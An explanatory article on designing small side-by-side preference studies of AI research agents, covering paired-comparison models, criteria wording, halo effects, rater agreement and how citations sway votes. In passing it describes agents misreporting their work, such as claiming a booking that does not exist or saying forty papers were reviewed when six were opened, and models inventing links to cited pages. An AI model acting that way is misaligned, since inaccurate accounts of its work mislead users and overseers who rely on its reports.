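# Comparing AI agents side by side on accuracy, transparency and experience, and what small preference studies can show

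## What a side-by-side preference study is

In a side-by-side preference study, each person sees what two AI systems produced for the same task and says which is better, often separately for accuracy, transparency and experience. Developers train AI models on such judgments, and buyers consult public leaderboards based on millions of them. A study inside a company or a university may be far smaller, with a dozen specialists and a handful of questions.

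### What an AI agent produces

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps. Given a question about two drugs, a research agent might run several searches, open some of the papers it finds, discard a few and write a report with citations. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from the AI company Anthropic, describes an agent as a language model combined with a "harness", the software that gives the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. People who compare two agents' outputs are judging each model and harness together, so the agent they prefer may have a better model or only a better search tool.

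*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where researchers compare AI-written answers to scientific questions. For each question, both models receive the same thirty passages from one search system, so a difference between the answers comes from the models. When two complete agents are compared, each does its own searching, and a difference can come from any part of either agent.

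The reader normally sees only the agent's final answer. The transcript, also called the trace or trajectory, is the complete record of the run, including every tool call and intermediate result. Anthropic distinguishes both from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the agent stops. For example, a flight-booking agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. A research agent changes little in the world, so the closest equivalent to checking the database is opening the cited sources to see whether they support its claims. Readers who check the sources or read the transcript are judging something different from readers who see only the final answer, and that difference alone can lead two people to disagree about the same pair of outputs.

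Agents also vary from run to run. An agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time, so Anthropic runs several trials of each task. A person comparing two outputs usually sees only one run of each agent, which may not be typical.

### Raters, criteria and votes

In a pairwise comparison, a person called the rater sees two outputs for the same task and says which is better. The raters in one study form its panel, and what the panel should look like depends on its purpose. In *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, Bradley (1953) explained this to food scientists. To detect a difference between products, he preferred three to ten good judges who could each repeat their own judgments over a larger untried group. To learn what consumers like, he wanted a large, untrained panel that represented the market. A public leaderboard resembles this consumer panel,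 while a dozen specialists resemble the small panel, so the specialists' votes are weak evidence of what the public would choose.

The criterion is the quality a rater is asked to judge. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone's first requirement for any comparison was that the experimenter specify the criterion. Different criteria can produce different winners. In July 2026, Arena, the company behind the leaderboard once called Chatbot Arena, reported only a weak positive correlation between models' human preference scores and their factuality scores. For example, a model that refuses to give an informative answer makes no factual errors, but people seldom prefer it.

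Blinding means hiding from raters which system produced which output, so that a system's reputation can't influence their votes. Chatbot Arena reveals the systems' names only after the vote.

A judgment is decisive when the rater picks a winner. Most platforms also let raters decline to pick one. Of the 20,832 votes that Zhao and colleagues report, 18,499 (89 percent) were decisive, 1,746 were ties, and in 587 the rater marked both answers as bad.

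### Why people compare instead of marking

Software can grade some tasks without human raters. It can run tests on a coding agent's program or check an answer about a company's third-quarter revenue against the correct figure. Research reports are harder to grade. Anthropic notes that experts disagree about whether a synthesis is comprehensive, that the facts shift as sources change, and that long, open-ended answers leave more room for mistakes. A scientific report also needs stronger sourcing than a market scan.

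An AI model can judge in place of a human, but Zhao and colleagues found that AI judges did poorly on scientific questions. The best one they tried, OpenAI's o3, matched the researchers' preferences 65.1 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but checking that would still require human votes.

Raters in a pairwise comparison choose between two answers instead of marking each out of ten, because they may not all use a scale in the same way. Bradley described this problem in food science, where one panel member might spread scores over the whole range while another stayed within a narrow band. He quoted two researchers, Harrison and Elder, who called such a scale a "rubber yardstick". They had repeatedly seen a wide gap between two samples' average scores shrink when they served a third, better sample alongside. In a pairwise comparison, a harsh marker who would give the two answers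 4 and 5 casts the same vote as a generous one who would give them 8 and 9.

The best recent evidence on this point comes from the chatbot leaderboard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1,260,967 blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. Across all these votes, an average of 17.1 percent were "both are bad", and for the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that were compared often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. Yet in 2024, the year with most of the data, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People's standards had apparently risen while their choices between two given models stayed the same. The vote log contains no prompts or answers, so the researchers could control for harder questions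 only indirectly, using tags for difficulty, language and subject. The rise remained after those controls, and it also appeared within the votes of the same person, as far as a network address can identify one.

### What a ranking leaves out

The drawback of this stability is that a forced choice doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. The same researchers' model of a vote explains why. Suppose a rater perceives the two answers as having quality q_A and q_B, and will accept nothing below a threshold r. A rater who is allowed to reject both answers does so when max(q_A, q_B) < r. If the rater has to pick a winner, only the sign of q_A − q_B matters, and r has no effect. The rater therefore picks a winner even when both answers to a medical question are dangerous. Thurstone's measuring scale has the same limit because its zero point is arbitrary. The experimenter picks one specimen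 and calls it zero.

Asking raters whether an answer is acceptable only partly fills the gap, because their standard for "acceptable" changes over time. Chen and colleagues estimate that a model drawn from the August 2024 contests would score about 78 percent against one drawn from May 2023. Yet voters were about as dissatisfied as before, with the share of "both are bad" votes across the whole platform going from 19.4 to 20.6 percent over that time. The researchers' remedy is to have people also judge a fixed set of reference pairs during the same period and compare the other verdicts with those.

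Each vote also counts the same whether the difference is small or large. Bradley acknowledged this as the usual criticism of ranking methods, but still favoured them where differences are small, because a scoring scale can then suggest more precision than the judges have.

### From handwriting to chatbots

Psychologists developed paired comparison to measure things for which no ruler exists. Among Thurstone's examples were the excellence of handwriting specimens and of children's drawings. He supposed that the impression a specimen makes fluctuates from one look to the next, so that a judge who meets the same pair twice may choose differently. The share of wins then measures distance: specimens far apart nearly always produce the same winner, and close ones split the vote. In the simplest version of his law,

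S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 × x₁₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the two specimens' positions and x₁₂ is the value on the standard normal curve that corresponds to the first specimen's share of wins. A specimen that wins 60 percent of the time has an x of 0.25 and stands 0.36 units above its rival, one unit being the standard deviation of the impressions a single specimen makes.

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the model that Arena's chatbot rankings use today. It assigns each item a "worth" π, and item i beats item j with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), so if i wins 60 percent of the time, its worth is 1.5 times j's. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, wrote that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had apparently proposed the model first, in 1929, for chess, and found that it and Thurstone's model give very similar results. Both models are useful for combining results from many different pairings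 into one ranking. With only two items, the worths are just the probabilities of each being chosen, so counting votes is enough.

Chatbot Arena opened the method to the public in spring 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous chatbots answer, and the visitor votes. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site began under LMSYS, a collaboration among several universities. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes and reported that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* put the total at over three million a year later, and by June 2026 Arena counted more than 82 million. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that Arena's paid evaluation service for AI laboratories and other companies was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

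Arena has moved away from side-by-side votes for agents. Its agent leaderboard, launched in June 2026, assigns each session a model at random and scores whether the user confirms that the task is done, whether praise outnumbers complaints, and how quickly the agent recovers from a failed command. A session can run to hundreds of turns, and few people would work through two of them in parallel. Arena keeps the side-by-side vote for shorter, self-contained exchanges. A research agent falls between the two, since its run may be long but ends in a document that a specialist can read in one sitting.

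### An invented study

Suppose a group wants to know which of two research agents, P and Q, serves specialists better. It asks twelve domain experts to compare the agents on five questions each, for a total of 60 comparisons. In each comparison, the expert chooses P, Q or neither on three criteria. Accuracy is whether the output is correct. Transparency is how fully it shows its sources, steps, assumptions and uncertainty. Experience is how the expert found reading or using it, including effort, clarity and satisfaction.

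A study can summarize the answers in several ways. An agent's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, out of either all comparisons or only the decisive ones, and a reader needs to know which. The win difference is the share of all comparisons an agent wins minus the share it loses. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, discards ties and uses the preference margin, δ, which is the distance between the decisive win rate and one half.

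| Criterion (invented study) | P | Q | Neither | P's win rate, all 60 | P's win rate, decisive only | P's win difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 27 | 18 | 15 | 45% | 60% | +15 points |
| Transparency | 14 | 36 | 10 | 23% | 28% | −37 points |
| Experience | 31 | 20 | 9 | 52% | 61% | +18 points |

On accuracy, P won 45 percent of the comparisons if the fifteen "neither" answers are included and 60 percent if they are excluded. The corresponding preference margin is 0.10. Among decisive judgments, P's lead on accuracy is almost the same as its lead on experience, but across all 60 comparisons P won less than half on accuracy and just over half on experience.

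Totals can also hide disagreement among the twelve experts. Bradley and Terry gave a small example in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, each comparing every pair of diets five times. One judge chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the other chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The combined counts were 8, 12 and 10, which suggests the judges had little preference. The chi-square statistic, which measures departure from what chance would produce, was only 1.07, and a value above 6 would be rare by chance. The same statistic for disagreement between the judges was about 8.5. In the invented study, P's 27 wins on accuracy could have come from all twelve experts or from as few as six.

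In this study of twelve experts and five questions, the experts more often chose P as more accurate and better to use, and Q as more transparent. It is unclear whether other experts or other questions would give the same totals, and whether 60 comparisons are enough to tell. It is also unclear whether the experts who answered "neither" on accuracy thought both outputs were right, thought both were wrong, or could not tell. Another open question is how the experts who chose P judged its accuracy, since the panel voted that Q showed more of its sources and steps.

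## Turning accuracy, transparency and experience into questions raters can answer

If a criterion has only a one-line definition, each expert has to decide a lot, such as whether to open the citations or rely on memory. The three criteria also cover different kinds of quality. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran a study, separates "correctness" criteria from "goodness" criteria. For correctness, someone can state what a perfect output would be, such as a text with no grammatical errors, while for goodness people can only say which of two outputs is better. Accuracy is mostly a matter of correctness, so a majority of raters can be wrong about it. Experience is a matter of goodness, so if most readers found P easier to read, there is no answer key that could prove them wrong. Transparency involves both, because whether a link leads to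 the passage that supports a claim is a fact, but how much explanation is enough depends on the reader.

### Accuracy

Raters report how correct an output seems, which may differ from how correct it is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer in an assertive or a cautious tone. Crowd workers marked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more in assertive answers. They also marked cautious answers as wrong more often than answers in the models' normal tone, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones. Specialists may be harder to mislead, but only if they check the answers for errors.

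Checking takes knowledge, and even a panel of specialists may lack it on a particular question. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024), raters could swap a question on an unfamiliar topic for another one. Checking also takes time. Raters in that study had seven minutes per example, which would not be enough for a research report with thirty citations.

Raters also need something to check outputs against. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026), two domain researchers compared pairs of medical summaries with the same evidence beside them, and could answer that the evidence was insufficient. Checking against a reference answer is faster, but raters may then mark down an output that is correct in a way the reference's writer did not foresee. Without a reference answer, the instructions should specify whether raters may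 look things up. Otherwise only some of them will, and their votes will measure different things.

The question must also make clear whether raters should judge accuracy against the facts or against the source material. A research agent can faithfully report a paper that is wrong, or state a true fact that the paper it cites does not contain. Hosking and colleagues asked separately whether an answer was factually incorrect "regardless of what the request said" and whether it misrepresented information in the request.

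"Which answer is more accurate?" is a vague question. A more usable version would be: "In each output, check the three claims that matter most to the answer, using any source you like. In which output did more of them hold up?" The rater now has to check claims before voting. Errors in trivial details stop counting, and a short output gains no advantage from making fewer claims. However, the vote no longer covers the rest of the output or anything the agent left out, so researchers who want to measure omissions need a separate question on completeness.

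### Transparency

*A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2023) defines transparency as the clarity and openness of the model's decision-making process, which someone reading a finished report can't see. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) grouped transparency with reliability, ethical conduct and safety in a single criterion, and participants called 65 percent of comparisons on it a tie. The researchers suggest that ordinary conversations seldom reveal these qualities, but a question about four qualities at once is also hard to answer when each response is better on some of them.

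For a research agent, transparency has at least four parts, and an agent can do well on one and badly on another.

| Part | A question raters can answer | How an agent can win here and lose on another part |
|---|---|---|
| Source quality | Which output rests on more authoritative sources? | It cites only systematic reviews, but gives no page or passage, so checking is slow |
| Verifiability | Choose the claim you would most want to check in each output. Where did you find its support sooner? | Every sentence links to an exact passage, but the passages are in blog posts |
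| Disclosure of steps | Which output gives a fuller account of what the agent searched for, left out and assumed? | It lists every search, then presents a shaky conclusion as settled |
| Admission of uncertainty | Which output better separates well-supported claims from doubtful ones? | It marks its doubts precisely, but cites nothing |

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked physicians five questions, including one on source quality and one on verifiability. Questions about uncertainty need particularly careful wording, because if raters are asked which output admits more uncertainty, an agent can win by hedging every sentence.

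Accuracy is separate from all of these parts. Lin, El and colleagues (2026), in *Data Journalist Agent*, built a system that links the claims in a news article to the line of code or the web page behind them. They note that the links make claims traceable but don't establish that they are correct. A false claim with a good link is highly verifiable, since a reader can quickly find out that it is false. Their rubric accordingly scored data transparency separately from whether the claims matched the data.

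An agent's account of its own steps can also be wrong. An agent may report that it reviewed forty papers when the transcript shows that it opened six. Raters who see only the report can judge how much the agent discloses, but they need the transcript to judge whether the disclosure is true.

The questions in the table give raters something more specific to look for than "Which agent is more transparent?", so researchers can report what the winner was better at. In the invented study, raters judged all four parts together. Q's 36 votes could reflect better sources, a longer reference list or more candid caveats, and readers can't tell which from the totals.

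### Experience

Experience also has several parts. Ease is how easily a person can get the agent to do what they want, clarity is whether the text is understandable, effort is how much mental work the reader has to do, and satisfaction is how pleased the person is afterwards. A terse report may be clear in every sentence but still take effort because the reader has to fill in the reasoning, and a friendly report may satisfy a reader even though it wastes their time.

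Only someone who has used the agent can rate some of these parts. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022) sorts measures by whether they concern the output or the process, and by whether they come from the user or a third party. In its question-answering task, users rate both fluency, which concerns the output, and ease, which concerns the process. The time taken and the number of queries also describe the process, but an outsider can measure them. The experts in the invented study read finished outputs, so they could judge clarity and the effort of reading. They couldn't judge ease, because they never had to rephrase a request or wait for a reply. A transcript would give them some second-hand evidence about ease by showing that someone else had to rephrase.

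When raters use the agents themselves, their expectations can distort their ratings. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each work with one language model on three tasks. Beforehand, each person saw a page that described the model accurately, as better than it was, or as worse than it was. Before use, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence at an average of 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those whose model had been undersold. The gap narrowed after use but did not close. How well people did on the tasks did not predict how their impressions changed (standardized coefficients of −0.01 and 0.11 on two scales, neither significant). Whether the model met their expectations did predict it (0.47 and 0.50), as did the change in their confidence. Each person rated only one model, so the size of the effect may differ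 in a side-by-side study. Still, satisfaction seems to depend heavily on what a person expected, which makes it the weakest of the four parts as evidence about the agent.

The question "Which agent gave you the better experience?" leaves each rater to decide which part of the experience to judge. Researchers could instead ask people who only read the outputs, "Which output took you less effort to understand well enough to act on?" They could ask people who used the agents, "With which agent did you have to correct or repeat yourself less?" Both questions are about something that happened to the rater, and researchers can compare the answers with reading times or message counts.

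### The halo effect

Even when questions are well worded, a rater's answers may all reflect one impression. Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which an overall impression or one striking quality influences judgments of other qualities. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) demonstrated it with 118 psychology students and a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a marked accent. Half the students watched a seven-minute interview in which he was warm and respectful towards his students. The other half watched one in which he was cold and distrustful, and said he gave weekly quizzes because students couldn't be trusted to do the reading. Each student then rated how much they would like him as a teacher, and how appealing or irritating they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

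Students' liking for him averaged 5.48 on an eight-point scale after the warm version and 3.18 after the cold one. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half the warm group liked his accent, and the great majority of the cold group found it irritating. He might have smiled more in the warm version, so the researchers showed both interviews without sound to 34 other students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both versions, so the earlier difference came from what he had said.

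The students did not notice this. Most of those the researchers asked denied that liking or disliking him had affected their other ratings, and many still denied it when questioned closely. Students in the cold group believed the reverse, that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him. A warning in the instructions is therefore unlikely to help much, because each rater will assume it applies to someone else.

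Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern with AI outputs. They included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowd workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, even though relevance should not affect either judgment. The researchers suspect that people decided early on that an answer was bad and then expected it to contain errors.

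The best-tested remedy is to ask about each criterion separately. *RankME* (2018) compared two ways of collecting ratings of computer-written sentences. In the first, crowd workers saw the input data and rated naturalness, informativeness and overall quality together. In the second, each criterion was a separate task, and people rating naturalness did not see the input. With ratings on a six-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and quality fell from 0.54 to −0.01. Agreement between raters on quality rose from 0.02 to 0.41, out of a maximum of 1. Agreement on informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.78, and informativeness and quality became more closely correlated, perhaps because raters saw the input data for both. The experiment separated the questions and hid the input at the same time, so it is unclear which change removed the correlation between naturalness and quality. *Evaluating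 the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) adopted both changes for a competition between language systems.

Varying the order of the criteria takes less effort. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal*, a review of how nurses' performance is rated, reports evidence that the order of criteria influences halo. If accuracy always comes first, the rater's answer on it can influence the other answers, and a random order spreads that influence across the criteria.

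A study can also assign each criterion to different raters, so that a rater's answer on one criterion can't influence their answer on another. This reduces the number of comparisons per criterion, which is a problem for a small panel. In the invented study, assigning four of the twelve experts to each criterion would give 20 comparisons per criterion instead of 60. The elegant layout can also still influence raters who are asked only about accuracy, because they see it, just as a student asked only about the instructor's accent would still have heard what he said. To remove that influence, the study has to hide the layout, for example by showing accuracy raters a plain list of each output's claims.

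Finally, raters can give a reason or mark a passage. Reasons can be sincere but wrong, as when the students in Nisbett and Wilson's cold group gave explanations that reversed cause and effect. A marked passage is better because someone else can check it. If an expert votes against Q on accuracy and marks a sentence that turns out to be correct, this shows that the vote was based on something other than accuracy.

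### Did raters keep the criteria apart?

One check is to code each answer as +1 for P, −1 for Q and 0 for neither, then correlate the accuracy codes with the experience codes across all 60 comparisons. A correlation near 1 means that you can predict one answer almost perfectly from the other. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) reports correlations between criteria in people's ratings of computer-written text across six tasks. Most were below 0.5, and the highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable a dialogue was.

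The totals in the invented study give only a partial answer. Q won 18 of the 60 comparisons on accuracy but 36 on transparency, so the answers on those two criteria must have differed in at least 18 comparisons. The answers on accuracy and experience could have matched in as many as 54. Counting how often each expert gave the same answer on all three criteria would show whether a few people account for most of the overlap. *Beyond reliability*, a paper on rating simulated medical emergencies, similarly checks the spread of each rater's scores within one performance. It also notes that there is no standard measure of halo.

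A high correlation may reflect a real link between qualities rather than halo. Nisbett and Wilson made this point about earlier research, noting that people with pleasant personalities might really be better looking on average. Similarly, an agent that reads its sources closely may be both more accurate and easier to verify. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore defines halo as the correlation beyond what true quality explains. To estimate it, a study needs an independent measure of quality. A low correlation can also come from raters answering at random, so the second check is whether different raters agree with each other on each criterion.

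The simplest measure of agreement is the share of comparisons on which two raters gave the same answer. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater had answered at random, in the same proportions as their actual answers. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows two invented pairs of raters, each judging the same 20 comparisons with no option to answer "neither".

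| | Votes evenly split | Q dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose P | 8 | 0 |
| Both chose Q | 8 | 16 |
| Disagreed | 4 | 4 |
| Observed agreement, pₒ | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement, pₑ | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

Both pairs of raters agreed on 80 percent of their 20 comparisons, but their kappas differ widely. In the first pair, each rater chose P ten times and Q ten times. They would agree by chance with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60, which is respectable. In the second pair, each rater chose Q eighteen times and P twice, but they never chose P on the same comparison. Their chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is higher than their actual agreement, so kappa is negative.

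Statisticians disagree about whether the second result reflects a problem with the raters or with kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that the paradox appears when one answer is much more common than the others. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the main objection to kappa, which is that two experts may both choose Q most of the time because Q is better, yet kappa treats that agreement as chance. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that an alternative, Gwet's AC1, stays close to the observed agreement in such cases. Kappa is still informative about the second pair, because they agree that Q usually wins but not on when it loses, so their votes are poor evidence about individual questions. Publishing the counts along with kappa lets readers see which situation applies.

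Agreement between raters varies widely by criterion. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which examines how people informally test language models, reports an average kappa between human raters of 0.20 for clarity and 0.01 for mental effort. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that raters' scores correlated at about 0.45 for answer quality and between 0.30 and 0.37 for hallucinations, which are false statements that models make up. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' study had a kappa of only 0.09 on verifiability. When agreement is this low, an agent's lead on the criterion may still be real if there are enough votes, but the raters probably understood the criterion differently.

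Calculating kappa requires at least two raters to judge the same outputs, and five shared questions are too few to estimate it for any one pair of experts. Researchers with a small panel can average kappa over many pairs, or test the wording on a few experts beforehand and ask those who disagreed how they understood the question.

### One question or several

The alternative is to ask only which output is better overall. This is quick and resembles the real decision, since a buyer can't combine P's accuracy with Q's transparency. People also find it easier to answer. Petrova and colleagues' participants declared a tie in only 10 percent of overall judgments. The halo effect also matters less, because the study makes no claim about separate qualities.

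An overall vote doesn't show how each rater weighed accuracy, transparency and experience. Hosking and colleagues had one group of people score answers overall and another mark specific errors in them. Refusing a request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. A group choosing a research agent for doctors might want factual errors to count more than refusals, and an overall vote would not reveal that raters had done the opposite. Separate questions would, and they also show developers what to fix. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)*, Kocaman, Kaya and colleagues (2025) asked doctors to choose between models separately on factuality, clinical relevance and conciseness, so readers can tell whether doctors preferred a model for its accuracy or its brevity.

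However, the number of questions grows quickly. Each expert in the invented study gives 15 answers if there is one question per criterion, but 45 if there is one on accuracy, four on transparency and four on experience. Tired raters are more likely to fall back on a general impression. Petrova and colleagues chose their criteria by running a pilot study and applying factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. This left four criteria, and they added the overall vote. A panel of twelve is too small for factor analysis, so the group has to decide beforehand which parts of the criteria would change its choice of agent, and drop the rest.

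If the group also wants an overall vote, it should ask for that last, on a separate screen, because raters who have already named a winner will tend to defend it. The experts can then vote for P overall even though they preferred Q on transparency, and the group can learn from this how much they cared about transparency when they had to choose. The group could not learn this by averaging the three criteria, because an average weights them equally.

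## When the more transparent or better-liked answer is not the more accurate one

Raters seldom check every claim in an answer, so they judge much of its accuracy from visible signs, most obviously citations. Citations are also part of what people mean by transparency, so a rater impressed by a long list of references may favour the same answer on both criteria. That is reasonable if the sources support the claims, but a rater who doesn't open them can't know whether they do.

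### Citations as a sign of accuracy

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes from visitors to Chatbot Arena on answers from AI models that search the web. To find out which features went with winning, the researchers added them to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that answer A beats answer B = (strength of A's model − strength of B's model) + γ × (difference in the feature)

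If γ is positive, answers with more of the feature win more often than expected from the strengths of the two models. For the number of citations, γ was 0.209. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one with more citations by one unit on the study's normalized scale would win about 55 percent of the time instead of 50.

Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones. To test whether voters preferred more citations because they meant better evidence, the researchers fetched the web pages cited in about 800 conversations and had a language model label each citation as supporting its claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. Contradicting citations had no significant effect, possibly because there were too few to measure one. In the irrelevant cases, the models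 had cited loosely related pages, made up a connection, or stated something slightly different from what the page said. Voters would have to open the page to notice any of these problems.

Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern among researchers who compared answers to scientific questions and voted on them. They had a language model separate supporting citations from irrelevant or contradicting ones. Supporting citations were associated with winning and the others with losing, and the two associations were almost equal in size.

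| | Miroyan and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | Visitors to a public website | 102 researchers with an hour's training |
| Sources | Each model searched the web | Both models received the same thirty passages |
| Number of citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| Supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154, together with contradicting ones |
| Contradicting citations | No significant effect | Counted with irrelevant ones |

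The simplest explanation is that the researchers knew more than visitors to a public website, who may know little about the subject they ask about. Each researcher had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had used AI literature tools before, so they were better placed to notice when a cited paper had nothing to do with the claim.

The two studies also differed in how the models got their sources. In Miroyan and colleagues' study, each model did its own searching, so an answer with many citations may have come from a model that searched more thoroughly. They tested two versions of Perplexity's sonar-pro, and the one that took in more search results cited more sources and won more often (63.9 against 57.6 percent). Voters may therefore have been rewarding better research rather than the citations themselves. In a separate test, the researchers hid the citations and compared a model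 with search against the same model without it. Voters still preferred the searching version for factual questions. In the other study, the models received identical passages, so a longer reference list was not a sign of a better search.

How the studies counted citations may also matter. An answer that makes more claims can include more citations, both supporting and irrelevant, and voters may have liked the extra claims rather than the citations. The language model may also have mislabelled some supporting citations as irrelevant, which would make the two coefficients more similar than they should be. And because Zhao and colleagues combined two categories, their negative coefficient could come mostly from contradictions. The contrast between the studies therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that experts penalize irrelevant citations and the public rewards them.

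A preference for certain kinds of source is just as hard to interpret. Visitors to the public site were less likely to choose answers that cited Wikipedia (−0.071) and more likely to choose ones that cited technical sites (+0.073) or social media (+0.057). When the researchers read the rejected answers, they found that some Wikipedia articles were too broad for the question and others were too old for questions about recent events, so the preference doesn't necessarily reflect poor judgment of sources.

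### Fewer citations, from more sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, looked more closely at what experts like about citations. They reanalyzed 12,249 votes from Zhao and colleagues, keeping only those with a winner and with citations in both answers, so their results are not independent of the earlier study. They measured the diversity of an answer's citations as

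−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. An answer that cites one paper seven times and three others once each has ten citations but scores only 1.36.

The experts preferred more diverse citations but fewer of them. An increase of one standard deviation in the difference in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and the same increase in the difference in number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. Zhao and colleagues, using largely the same votes, had found that the number of citations had a small positive effect. The effect probably turned negative because Hou and colleagues compared answers of equal diversity, length and distinctness of content. When two answers match in these ways, the extra citations in one mostly repeat sources it has already cited, which adds clutter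 but no new evidence.

They found the same two preferences, but stronger, in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another collection of scientific questions, with effects of +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number. The annotators, who came from a pool of 31 people with PhD-level training, also penalized mismatches by 10.1 points per standard deviation. A mismatch was a citation number in the text with no entry in the reference list, or an entry that the text never mentioned. A careful reader can spot these without opening a source, so the penalty shows that the annotators looked at the references, but not that they checked whether the sources supported the claims.

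All of these results are correlations. Hou and colleagues ran a more direct test by giving four AI judges the same answer with different citations. When the researchers scrambled the titles or changed the publication years, the judges' preference for the altered answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. When they swapped the web addresses, so that titles and links no longer matched, it fell by only 2.0 to 4.0 points. The judges could not open the links, so they could respond only to how the references looked, much as human raters do when they don't open links.

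In the invented study, Q may have won its transparency votes because its sources were good or just because it listed many of them. The group could sample citations from each output, check whether they support the claims they are attached to, and see whether experts still chose Q where its citations were poor.

### Clinicians' preferences and the safety of answers

Raters asked which answer is better overall can draw on many more cues, including how clear, complete and confident each answer seems. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such votes track safety in medicine. It used data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians evaluate AI answers to clinical questions. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 blinded comparisons of answers from 13 models.

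Clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria. The study focuses on harmlessness (the answer recommends nothing dangerous) and accuracy (the answer is correct and follows current guidelines). A score of −1 means a notable problem that could mislead, and −2 means a severe failure. The researchers counted both as failures. The table shows six of the models, all now dated, in order of preference.

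| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures | Judged on heart-tracing images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% | Yes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% | Yes |

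The model that clinicians preferred most failed on harmlessness in 18 percent of its ratings, more than any other model. Llama 3.3, which they ranked near the bottom, failed in only 6.8 percent. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

The evidence for this is mixed when whole models are compared. The researchers illustrate the danger with a 10.8-point gap in harmlessness failures between the most preferred model and a more conservative one, Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second most preferred model, and the third most preferred had the lowest harmlessness failure rate of all. Calculated from the twelve models for which the paper lists results, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failures is about −0.06, which is practically no relationship. The paper's plot gives −0.61, which the listed results do not reproduce.

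Even a correlation near zero is hard to interpret, because the models did not answer the same questions. Different specialties chose different models to test, and the questions varied widely in difficulty. Clinicians gave failing accuracy scores to 86.9 percent of answers about electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, but to 2.9 percent of answers about reproductive health. Five models had to interpret electrocardiogram images, and they have the five highest accuracy failure rates.

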